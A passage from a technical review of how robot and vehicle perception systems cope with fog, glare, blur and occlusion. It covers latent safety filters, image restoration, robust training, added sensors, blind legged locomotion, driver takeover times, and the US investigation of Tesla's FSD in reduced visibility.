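| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe reduced failures but intervened five times as often as the ordinary filter. A version that didn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty had a similar failure rate (18%) but left 28% of runs unfinished.

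The team replayed 50 action sequences on a real robot arm playing Jenga, all of which had previously made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the ordinary filter. Because the test used only sequences that had already failed, it doesn't show how often UNISafe would interrupt a good move.

The benefit also depends on how much the training data leaves out. In a simulated driving task, the team first trained the filters on only 1,000 runs that never entered an unsafe state. The ordinary filter distinguished safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, compared with 84% for UNISafe. After the team added 1,000 random runs, both filters reached 97%.

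### When the image does not contain the hazard

More recordings don't help if the camera can't capture the quantity that the safety constraint depends on. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two forms of this problem. In an estimation gap, the sensor data don't show whether the robot is breaking the constraint now. In a prediction gap, the data show a failure once it happens but aren't enough to predict it reliably.

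To create an estimation gap, researchers had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C, but a colour camera can show only that the wax is melting, not how hot it is. A filter with only colour images lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera as well, it lifted the pan in all 20.

A related simulation shows that a filter can get such a constraint badly wrong. A vehicle heated up while it was on a hot plate, but its colour images showed the damage only after it left. The filter trained on these images kept the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated without any visible sign of failure.

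In the experiment on the prediction gap, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show spilled rice but not whether the bottle contained any. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once.

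Kim and colleagues also measured how well the current safety label can be determined from an image, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In the wax task, colour images scored 0.22 and thermal images 0.80. The difference in ordinary accuracy was much smaller, 87% against 97%, because a classifier can score highly by calling most images safe. In the rice task, colour images scored 0.96 because a spill is obvious once it happens. Since the measure covers only the current label, it can't detect a prediction gap, so the team also checks the world model's predictions against recorded outcomes.

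The team tested one fix for each gap. For the wax, they trained a world model to reproduce thermal images from colour images, then ran the filter without the thermal camera. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier on average and at much more variable temperatures than the filter with a thermal camera. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, but still couldn't detect when the wax was getting too hot.

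For the rice, the team used conformal prediction to set each filter's maximum acceptable spill probability, which was 2% for the camera-only filter and 24% for the filter with touch. Both then allowed a spill in 14% of trials with a full bottle, but the camera-only filter, which had less information, blocked harmless movements far more often. With an empty bottle, it allowed the pouring movement in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

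### Adjusting caution to observed errors

The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car on a slippery patch that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in its training data. UNISafe's uncertainty estimate stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Their own filter, published in September 2026, checks the world model's predictions against later images:

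1. The world model predicts the next latent state, ẑ.
2. When the next image arrives, the encoder computes the latent state z from it, and the filter records the error ‖z − ẑ‖.
3. The filter uses the recorded errors to calculate a radius that should cover a chosen share of future errors, such as 80%.
4. Before the next action, the filter searches the latent states within that radius of the new prediction and uses the lowest value it finds.

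This resembles the buffer for perception error in a robust CBF, but the size of the buffer now depends on errors observed during operation. The filter sets it by adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts a working miss rate αₜ after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, λ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last error was larger than the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). With the team's values of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and a hit raises it by 0.01. One miss balances four hits, which pushes the long-run miss rate towards 20% even if conditions change. The radius can adjust as soon as the next image arrives, whereas the adaptive alarm threshold of Jadhav and colleagues requires the outcome of a whole episode.

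The guarantee takes time to become useful because the measured miss rate can still be off target by up to 17/T after T steps. After 100 steps, which take the real robot almost seven seconds at 15 steps per second, the rate can still be off by 17 percentage points.

The filter also caps the radius, because a very large one would include latent states that match no physical situation. The cap weakens the guarantee considerably. With the settings for the real arm, the guarantee is only that in at least 75% of runs, the error will exceed the radius in no more than 45% of steps, plus the 17/T allowance. It also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter offers no formal guarantee of safety.

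Researchers tested four filters on a real arm in 480 runs, replaying recordings in which the robot used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the replay jerked the tomato out of the pan, the ordinary latent filter prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the images were ten frames (0.67 s) late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. The search for the lowest value roughly doubled the computing time to 40 ms per step, which was still within the 67 ms available.

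In a simulated task with altered timing or delayed images, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often left the task unfinished. The new filter succeeded most often, though it also left more runs unfinished than it did under normal conditions.

### Measuring excessive caution

A filter can also be too cautious because its encoder discards information. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) explain in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a safe scene and a dangerous one can have the same latent state. The filter must then treat them alike, so it can't refuse the dangerous action without also refusing the safe one.

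To measure this, the team groups recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken in similar latent states. The "overlap" is the share of safe actions in cells that also contain a dangerous action. Suppose a recording contains 100 safe actions, and 30 of them share a cell with a dangerous one. The overlap is then 30%, which is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter making one decision per cell can refuse if it refuses every recorded dangerous action.

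The team compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball past a block that changes position between episodes. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions accepted, block only | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's encoder | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Same, with safety labels added to its training | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
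| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block, compared with 7% with the separate encoder.

The first filter met its 2% target overall but accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The team also tested 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The first filter never judged both scenes in a pair correctly. The block was visible in the images, so the encoder must have discarded it.

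The overlap depends on how finely the team divides the latent states. For the separate encoder, it was 52–54% with half as many groups and 37% with twice as many. A trained filter can also distinguish between actions within a cell, so the third filter could refuse only 16.1% of safe actions. The refusal rates also depend on the quality of the classifier. With a classifier that received the true positions of the ball and block, the rate was 25.9%, higher than for the filter with the separate encoder. All these results come from one maze with clear images.

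### Fog, blur and frozen frames

None of the filter tests above used fog, motion blur or a frozen image. Nakamura and colleagues changed the bag's colour and the background, Seo and colleagues mainly tested unfamiliar actions, and Cao and Bansal changed the dynamics and delayed the images. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) tested another latent filter with different surfaces on a robot's spatula. These experiments provide evidence about unfamiliar scenes and movements, but little about images that have lost information.

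UNISafe's failure rates are based on the assumption that no unexpected visual disturbance occurs. The filter can stop the robot if even the backup action is too uncertain. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working when a block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different. Seo and colleagues show only examples of this and do not report rates of missed or false stops. Dense fog could also defeat this stopping rule, as it can any ensemble, by hiding a car so completely that the networks' predictions agree.

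The delayed-image test in *When World Models Lie* is the closest to a frozen camera, but a delayed image still changes as the robot moves. If the image froze while the robot was moving, the world model would predict motion that the image didn't show, so the prediction error would probably grow and make the filter more cautious. If the arm were still while a person walked towards it, the frozen image would match the prediction, so the error would stay small and the filter could become less cautious as the person approached.

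Slowly thickening fog could have a similar effect, because the filter compares its prediction with the encoder's interpretation of the image, not with the true scene. Without the cap, the long-run miss rate of 20% would still hold in fog, but it would measure only how well the prediction and the interpretation agree, and both could be wrong about the same hidden car.

The 14% spill rate in the rice task and the 2% miss rate in the maze don't transfer to fog either, because both depend on calibration with clear images. A separate safety encoder can keep details that the world model's encoder discards, but Mootz and colleagues show that it can't recover details missing from the image.

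Some evidence on glare and old frames comes from driving agents that use world models but have no latent safety filter. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) measure "surprise", the difference between the latent state the world model predicts and the one it infers from new sensor data. Their agent ignores the inputs that cause the most surprise. In the CARLA simulator, performance was fairly stable under glare that turned whole frames white, because the agent consistently identified the affected inputs. When the team reused old frames, performance in all three driving tasks fell almost steadily as the delay grew. At least one input always stayed clean, and some inputs were simulator-generated overhead views that a real car wouldn't have.

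## Recovering or replacing the missing information

Wider margins and safety filters can make a machine more careful when its images are poor, but they don't supply the information missing from those images. Four remedies are meant to supply it or let the machine work without it. Each draws on a different source, which limits what it can recover.

| Remedy | Source of the information | What it can't recover |
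|---|---|---|
| Restoring the image | What remains of the image, plus patterns learned from clean images | An object that left no trace in the image |
| Training on corrupted images | Faint evidence that an ordinary model ignores | An object that left no trace in the image |
| Adding a different sensor | A new measurement of the scene | Anything the new sensor can't measure |
| Relying on the body's own sensing | Joint angles, balance and contact with the ground | Anything the robot hasn't touched yet |

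### Restoring the image

The Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), which Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues published in February 2026, is a neural network that sits between the camera and the VLA. It receives a corrupted image and outputs an estimate of the clean one, so the VLA needs no retraining. The team trained it in three steps:

1. They ran existing VLAs in simulation without faults and kept one successful run per task, for 10 LIBERO tasks and 50 tasks from Meta-World, another set of simulated arm tasks.
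2. They split the runs into 48,660 frames and made a corrupted copy of each, with a black square over the centre, random noise, black horizontal lines or water drops.
3. They trained one network for each set of tasks to turn the corrupted copies back into the originals.

The training minimises 10·L₁ + L_SSIM + 0.05·L_adv. L₁ is the average difference between restored and original pixels, and L_SSIM compares their brightness, contrast and structure. L_adv comes from a second network that tries to tell restored images from real ones, so minimising it makes the restorations look more real. The table shows success rates without and with CRT.

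| Images | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% → 89% | 43% → 33% | 58% → 47% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% → 89% | 16% → 11% | 33% → 41% |
| Random noise | 87% → 79% | 13% → 4% | 28% → 35% |
| Lines over 20% of the image | 62% → 89% | 1% → 15% | 20% → 41% |
| Lines over 50% of the image | 2% → 87% | 0% → 3% | 21% → 32% |
| Water drops | 68% → 87% | 11% → 15% | 40% → 43% |

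CRT almost cancelled the effect of the black lines on π0.5, but it lowered the model's performance on noisy images from 87% to 79%, a drop the paper lists among its recoveries. CRT also lowered SmolVLA's performance on clean images by 10 or 11 points. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest running CRT only when a monitor detects corruption, which would avoid that loss if the monitor were reliable.

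The recovery from the black square is surprising, because the square hides the middle of the workspace and CRT restores each frame separately. The network has to guess what is behind the square from the surrounding image and from what it learned about the same tasks in training. That guess can be good enough when the objects are in familiar places, and π0.5 may also get help from its other camera. But no training image showed a person's hand, so if a hand reached into the hidden area, CRT would probably fill it with empty table.

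The training objective does little to prevent this. A fingertip that covers 20 × 20 pixels takes up 0.3% of a 360 × 360 image. If it differs from the table by 100 brightness levels, removing it adds only 0.3 levels to the average pixel error. Making the whole image one level too bright would increase the error about three times as much.

*HalluGen (2025)* presents a method for studying hallucinations, or false details, in restored images and distinguishes two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the degraded image, so software could detect them by comparing the two images. Extrinsic hallucinations are consistent with the degraded image but still wrong. For example, if fog completely hides a distant car and the restored image shows an empty road, comparing the two images would not reveal the error.

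Cohen (2024) proved in *Looks Too Good To Be True* that the lowest achievable uncertainty rises as restored images become more realistic. For perfectly realistic images, it is at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the restoration problem. A simple example with squared error also gives a factor of two. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 (a dark car) or 100 (the road), guessing 50 looks blurred and always has a squared error of 2,500. Picking 0 or 100 at random looks sharp but is wrong by 100 half the time, so the average squared error is 5,000.

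In the *FogDrive* simulations, Panwar and colleagues tested whether removing fog from images helps a vehicle detector trained on clear images. At 50 m of visibility, the best defogging method raised the detector's score from 0.272 to 0.438, compared with 0.647 for a detector trained on foggy images. At all three fog densities, the best method recovered only 40% to 50% of the score lost to fog.

The Dark Channel Prior, a formula from 2009 that needs no training, worked best at 50 m. A modern network fine-tuned on *FogDrive* produced images with about a tenth of the squared pixel error, but the detector did worse with them. Panwar and colleagues explain that the old formula exaggerates outlines and contrast, which detectors need more than faithful colours and textures.

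Restoring a foggy image can also damage information that the fog left intact. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog (2026)* reports that the resulting halos and distorted edges can alter the few pixels a distant drone occupies.

The CRT study measured only task success, and the fog studies measured only detection and tracking. None counted collisions or other violations of a safety constraint.

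### Training on corrupted images

*On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes RobustVLA, a training method that prepares a vision-language-action (VLA) model for faults in its images, instructions and movements. The method needs only recorded demonstrations. A different method with the same name, described in *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses reinforcement learning and penalises the model if its actions change sharply when the image changes slightly.

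Starting from the VLA π0, they combine three training goals:

- The model should still reproduce the demonstrated actions from clean inputs.
- It should produce the same actions when the image or instruction is corrupted.
- It should also fit slightly altered actions, with the alterations chosen to increase the training error as much as possible. This prepares it for small errors in its own movements.

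At each step, the method chooses the input corruption with the highest value of r + α√(ln n / nᵢ), where r is how much the corruption has been raising the training error, n is the number of steps so far, nᵢ is the number of times the method has used that corruption, and α sets how strongly it favors corruptions it has rarely used. Suppose α is 1 and n is 100. A corruption with r = 0.6 that has been used 50 times scores 0.90, while one with r = 0.2 that has been used only five times scores 1.16. The method therefore tries the rarer one again before treating it as harmless.

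Guo and colleagues tested the result on LIBERO under 17 disturbances: six to the images, five to the actions, three to the surroundings and three to the instructions. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Disturbance | π0 | With RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Random image noise | 51.4% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 93.8% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| Changed colours | 61.7% | 69.5% |
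| Constant error in the actions | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| External force on the arm | 37.1% | 40.8% |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6% | 76.6% |

The choice of corruptions mattered. A version trained on randomly selected corruptions, without the other parts of the method, averaged about 62%, no better than the original model. The gains were largest for some of the image faults and small for external force, which was absent from training. The motion blur must have been mild, since π0 handled it without the method, and the tests included no fog or glare.

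On a real robot arm with 25 demonstrations per task, RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5% of disturbed trials of one task, compared with 37.5% for π0. With 100 demonstrations, RobustVLA succeeded in 95% and π0 in 65%. Guo and colleagues mention that the other models sometimes knocked over the bowl, but they report only success rates, so the benefit for safety is unknown.

There is also reason to doubt that this training makes a robot safer, because a robot that can't rule out a hand behind a smear on the lens should move more slowly than one with a clear view. Guo and colleagues argue that corrupting an image doesn't change the physical scene, so the best action stays the same. That is true if the robot knows the scene, but training it to act identically when it doesn't teaches it to ignore its uncertainty instead of widening its safety margin.

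*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits training into two stages, because training on corrupted inputs teaches a model to ignore details it needs when inputs are clean. The first stage introduces corrupted instructions and then corrupted images, gradually increasing the severity of each. The second stage uses only clean data, to restore precision. The table gives OpenVLA's average success rates. Disturbances labelled "new" were absent from training.

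| Training | Familiar instruction faults | New instruction faults | Familiar image faults | New image faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.1% | 44.9% | 47.0% | 68.6% |
| Clean and corrupted data mixed | 65.6% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
| Two stages | 68.1% | 55.8% | 51.3% | 68.6% |

The method helped greatly with garbled instructions but hardly at all with new image faults, which were noise that changed from frame to frame. With one type of this noise, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 73% to 67%. Separating the stages also made almost no difference for familiar image faults.

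In a comparison using OpenVLA, STRONG-VLA succeeded in 69% of episodes with changed colours, and RobustVLA in 38%. With strong random noise, STRONG-VLA succeeded in 1% and RobustVLA in 61%. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap under noise to RobustVLA's training on stronger noise. Training on corrupted inputs appears to protect a model mainly against the corruptions its developers emphasised.

The *FogDrive* results support this view, but they also show that training can work well when the training and test conditions match. At 100 m visibility, a detector trained on that fog scored 0.716, compared with 0.692 for an ordinary detector in clear air. Panwar and colleagues suggest that the fog hid distracting backgrounds while the labelled vehicles, all within 100 m, stayed visible. In separate lidar tests, training on a mixture of fog densities gave the best detection score in five of six comparisons.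 However, training cannot restore missing lidar returns, and in dense fog the lidar received almost none from beyond 36 m.

STRONG-VLA's tests also measured only task success. This is a serious gap, because training on blacked-out wrist images had earlier raised both a robot arm's success rate and its rate of unwanted contact.

### Adding an event camera

E-VLA, which Zhai and colleagues published in April 2026, adds event-camera data to SmolVLA to help it when images are dark or blurred. The system turns the latest 2,000 events, which typically span about 23 milliseconds, into an image.

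The team tested two ways to use that image. The simpler one draws the events over the camera image and needs no extra network. The other is an "event adapter", a network that mixes features from the events into four layers of SmolVLA's visual encoder. It adds 13 million parameters, less than 3% of the model. During training, the team randomly removed the camera image so the model would learn to use the events.

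A real robot arm then had to pick up an object and put it in a cup under progressively dimmer light. "Brightened" images are camera images enhanced by a program called RetinexNet.

| Light | Camera only | Brightened | Events drawn over image | Event adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 lux | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 lux | 35% | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| 25 lux | 0% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| 20 lux | 0% | 10% | 60% | 90% |

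Brightening the image helped until the camera recorded almost nothing, after which only the events provided enough information. Each figure comes from only ten object positions and includes partial credit for picking up the object. The camera was unusually insensitive, producing slightly dark images even at 200 lux. A better ordinary camera might therefore work at 20 lux, although every camera fails when the light is low enough.

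When the team trained the models only in bright light, the adapter still succeeded 45% of the time at 20 lux, while the camera-only model failed every time. Events also helped with blur. At an exposure of 300 ms, they raised success from 40% to 85% with the adapter and 90% with the overlay. At 1,000 ms, the adapter raised success from zero to only 25%.

The new sensor had its own limitations. Events record changes in brightness, not colour, so the arm often put objects in the wrong cup when it had to sort them by colour in poor light. An object in the gripper could also block the wrist camera's view, so that neither kind of sensor could see where the arm had to stack it. Zhai and colleagues measured task success, not collisions or contact force. A motionless hand in front of a motionless camera produces almost no events, so a constraint on distance to people would need a separate test.

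### Combining cameras, lidar and radar

When a car combines several sensors, its software can leave out a missing camera image. But if there is snow on the lens, the camera still sends an image to the network, which may process the snow as information about the road.

*RAF* measured this effect on real recordings from bad weather by adding a camera to two detectors that used lidar and radar, L4DR and 3D-LRF. The table shows how well each version located cars, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

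| Detector | Camera view | No camera | Camera added | Camera added with *RAF* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | Clear | 77.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| L4DR | Partly covered | 78.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| L4DR | Fully covered | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF | Clear | 68.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| 3D-LRF | Partly covered | 73.0 | 65.5 | 74.5 |
| 3D-LRF | Fully covered | 38.8 | 30.8 | 38.4 |

Ordinary fusion helped when the camera had a clear view but made results worse when snow, rain or fog obscured it. *RAF* avoids most of this harm by estimating a reliability R between 0 and 1 for each part of the image. It multiplies the camera's features in each part by 0.2 + 0.8R, so features from a completely unreliable area keep a fifth of their strength.

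To train the reliability estimate, the researchers labelled whole recordings as clear, partly covered or fully covered. The network then learned to compare the camera's features with lidar and radar features from the same place. When the network learned reliability from detection errors alone, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4.

*RAF* can't recover what a fully covered camera misses, so at best it then matches the detector without a camera. It also estimates reliability only for the camera, so if dense fog weakens the lidar while the camera still has a usable view, *RAF* can't reduce the lidar's influence in the same way.

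Other systems vary how much they rely on each sensor. *SARFusion (2026)* chooses camera data, lidar data or a combination separately for each object, which suits cases where low sun blinds only part of the view. *SAMFusion (2025)* adds radar and a gated near-infrared camera, and weights the sensors partly by distance. A gated camera sends out light pulses and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns, which excludes much of the glare from nearby fog. *SB-BEVFusion (2026)* adds a module designed to keep a camera–lidar detector working when either input is missing or corrupted.

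All four papers evaluate object detection. A higher detection score should help a car keep its distance, but none of the results measure how often a car would break that constraint.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla's driving system relies on cameras, while Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras with lidar and radar. Supporters of camera-only systems argue that extra sensors create conflicts. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software must decide which reading to use, and a wrong choice can cause a crash or needless braking. Supporters of combining sensors answer that a camera-only car has no independent measurement to fall back on when fog or glare makes its cameras unusable.

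When sensors disagree, the outcome depends heavily on how the software resolves the conflict. Suppose that in fog a camera detects 60% of stopped cars and a radar detects 90%, and that their misses are independent. A vehicle that brakes when either sensor detects a stopped car will brake for 96% of them, while one that requires both detections will brake for only 54%, fewer than with the camera alone. But braking on either detection also means braking for every false alarm from each sensor.

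*RAF* partly supports each side. Its lidar–radar detectors often did worse when a camera was added naively, so conflict between sensors is a problem. With reliability estimates, however, the camera helped when its view was clear or partly covered and did little harm when it was covered. This suggests that developers can manage much of the conflict without removing sensors.

Adding a sensor can still help only slightly. In *FogDrive*, adding radar to a camera–lidar detector raised its score by only 0.008 to 0.013, and the gain was smallest in the densest fog, even though the simulation did not degrade the radar data. Panwar and colleagues note that the radar faced only forwards, so it covered only 43.4% of the labelled vehicles, and that it lacked data on how strongly each object reflected its signal. In ADAC's fog tests, a Nio with radar and a camera reacted poorly when visibility was below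 20 m.

The case for several sensors is stronger for driving in fog, because radar can detect objects that leave no usable trace in a camera image. But a camera-only car that slows to match its visibility could still be safer than a car with radar that keeps its speed and ignores the radar's warnings. These studies compare detection scores, so they can't show which approach causes fewer crashes.

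### Walking without reliable vision

A legged robot can feel the ground through proprioception, which fog and glare don't affect. In *Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild* (2022), Miki and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to combine proprioception with measurements of the terrain ahead. Their controller used memory of earlier measurements and an attention mechanism that can change how much weight each input gets.

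Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, argue that such methods largely assume that vision remains at least partly informative. Their own controller, published in November 2026, can shut vision out completely. They trained it in two stages:

1. A "teacher" controller learned to walk in simulation with an accurate map of the terrain. The training sometimes hid the map, so the teacher also learned to walk blind.
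2. A "student" learned to copy the teacher using images from a depth camera, which measures distance at each pixel. When the training corrupted those images, the student had to copy the teacher's blind walking.

The student also estimates how uncertain its visual features are. A gate uses this estimate to produce a score between 0 and 1. When the score falls below 0.5, the gate replaces the visual features with zeros, and it restores them only when the score reaches 0.8. The gap between the thresholds stops the robot from switching rapidly between walking with and without vision.

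In simulation with strongly corrupted images, the robot crossed slopes, stairs and rough ground in 95% to 100% of episodes. Without the gate and the uncertainty estimate, that fell to 73% to 96%. When the teacher had not been trained to walk blind, the student failed every time, so the ability to walk blind mattered more than detecting when to use it.

Wang and colleagues tested a real robot with a covered lens, a flashlight, a waving mirror and other disturbances, running five trials per condition. The robot succeeded in nearly all conditions, but strong motion blur on stairs reduced its success rate to 60% at 0.5 m/s and 40% at 1 m/s. They also warn that the uncertainty estimate isn't calibrated, so a value of 2 doesn't correspond to any particular error in the terrain.

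*VB-Com (2025)* switches a humanoid to a separate controller that does not use vision when poor perception disrupts its walking. *KiVi (2025)* processes vision and proprioception separately. With the camera covered, its four-legged robot walked more cautiously but remained stable.

*CAP (2026)* trains a world model to reconstruct clean depth images from corrupted ones, while a second network tracks the robot's body from proprioception. The controller uses both at all times instead of switching suddenly, because a partly covered camera can still provide useful information. The table shows successes by a real humanoid.

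| Camera | Stairs | Platform | Gap | Mixed course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partly covered | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully covered | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The robot could climb stairs by touch, but it couldn't detect a gap before stepping into it. Five trials are too few to give precise success rates, but the contrast between stairs and the other obstacles is clear. Reconstruction also has the same weakness as image restoration. After a long loss of vision, the world model predicts terrain like that in its training, and *CAP* acknowledges that this prediction can differ from the real ground.

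The tests in *PROOF* and *CAP* measured whether the robots crossed the terrain, not how hard they fell or what they hit. *PROOF* penalised unwanted contacts during training but doesn't report them in its evaluation. *CAP* states that it doesn't yet address safety when a robot loses vision on terrain that requires it, and calls for ways to recover from failed steps.

Proprioception is even less useful for keeping a minimum distance from people. A robot can safely detect a stair by touching it, but a robot that detects a person by touch has already violated the minimum distance.

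## Warning a driver and handing over control

When a car's camera fails or is covered in mud, the driver may still see the road clearly through the windscreen. In dense fog, the driver may see no farther than the camera, so the car has to slow down even if the driver takes over. A handover also takes time, during which the car keeps moving.

### From the first fog to effective control

Suppose a car enters fog at 30 m/s (108 km/h) while its software is driving.

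| Stage | Example time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects that visibility has dropped | 2.0 s | 60 m |
| It alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| The driver looks up and understands the problem | 3.0 s | 90 m |
| The driver takes the wheel and starts braking | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| Total | 7.0 s | 210 m |

Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 75 m, so the car stops 285 m after entering the fog. At half the speed it would stop after about 124 m, because the distance covered during the delay halves and the braking distance falls to a quarter.

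Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alert to the driver's first steering, braking or other deliberate input, so it excludes the time the software needs to detect the problem. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 s. Drivers reacted faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they were holding a device such as a phone. They also reacted faster to alerts with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones.

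Many of those studies put drivers in an emergency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead let 26 people in a driving simulator take over when they felt ready. The median takeover time was about 4.6 s for people watching the road and 6.1 s for people reading, but the slowest driver took almost 26 s.

| Takeover time | Distance at 50 km/h | At 108 km/h | At 130 km/h |
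|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s (average of 129 studies) | 38 m | 81 m | 98 m |
| 4.6 s (median, watching the road) | 64 m | 138 m | 166 m |
| 6.1 s (median, reading) | 85 m | 183 m | 220 m |
| 26 s (slowest driver) | 361 m | 780 m | 939 m |

Drivers can take hold of the wheel before they can control the car effectively. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers needed about 35 to 40 s to steer steadily again. At 30 m/s, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. These figures come mostly from simulated drives in good visibility, so they may be too low for a driver who looks up and finds fog ahead.

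### Who has to notice the problem

How much a late alert matters depends on what the driver was supposed to be doing before it. The engineering body SAE distinguishes partial automation (Level 2), a form of driver assistance, from conditional automation (Level 3).

| | Driver assistance | Conditional automation |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, throughout | The system, until the driver takes over |
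| Who must notice that visibility is too poor | The driver, with or without an alert | The system |
| What happens if nobody responds | Depends on the design | SAE's definition relies on the driver to respond, but UN Regulation No. 157 also requires a lane-keeping system to stop the car by itself |

Even an attentive driver in an assisted car needs a warning that the sensors are degraded, because the driver can see the fog but not what the software has detected. If the software misses a stopped car that the driver can see through the glare, the driver has no reason to intervene until their own car fails to brake.

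Suppose the car travels at 30 m/s and normally starts braking 120 m before a stopped vehicle. If the driver takes one second to realise that the car isn't braking and another to press the pedal, only 60 m remain. The car needs 75 m to stop, so it hits the stopped vehicle at about 48 km/h, even though the driver was watching the road throughout.

### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

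Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, despite its name. In its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), Tesla states that FSD (Supervised) requires active driver supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. The system detects the road using only cameras, an approach that is disputed.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The agency initially wanted to know whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

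On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one and one with a reported injury. The upgrade document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), focuses on Tesla's "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this runtime monitor when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021.

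In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, the agency found more crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If an alert comes one second before impact, a driver with the average takeover time of 2.7 s will respond 1.7 s too late.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The effect might only have been an earlier alert, so the analysis doesn't establish that the update would have prevented any of them. NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the updated one, and is examining six more incidents that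 may be related.

### What the regulator asked about timing

On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) divides the handover into intervals much like those in the fog example:

| Interval | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| From the fog, glare or dust coming into view to the system recognising it | Detection delay |
| From recognition to the decision to keep driving or disengage | Decision delay |
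| From detection to the alert | Warning delay |
| From the alert to disengagement | How long the system keeps driving while the driver reacts |
| From the last visibility alert to the crash, for each crash | How much time the driver actually had |

The fourth interval matters because the system can disengage before the driver is ready. If it disengages 2 s after the alert and the driver takes 4.6 s to respond, nobody controls the car for 2.6 s, during which it travels 78 m at 30 m/s. NHTSA therefore also asked whether the car brakes or steers at or before disengagement, and asked for Tesla's research on driver reaction times.

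The agency also wants to know why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and how it tested the effect on safety. Removing the chime is a concern because research on takeover times shows that drivers tend to respond more slowly to an alert they can only see. But a less intrusive alert could make sense if the old one went off so often that drivers had learned to ignore it.

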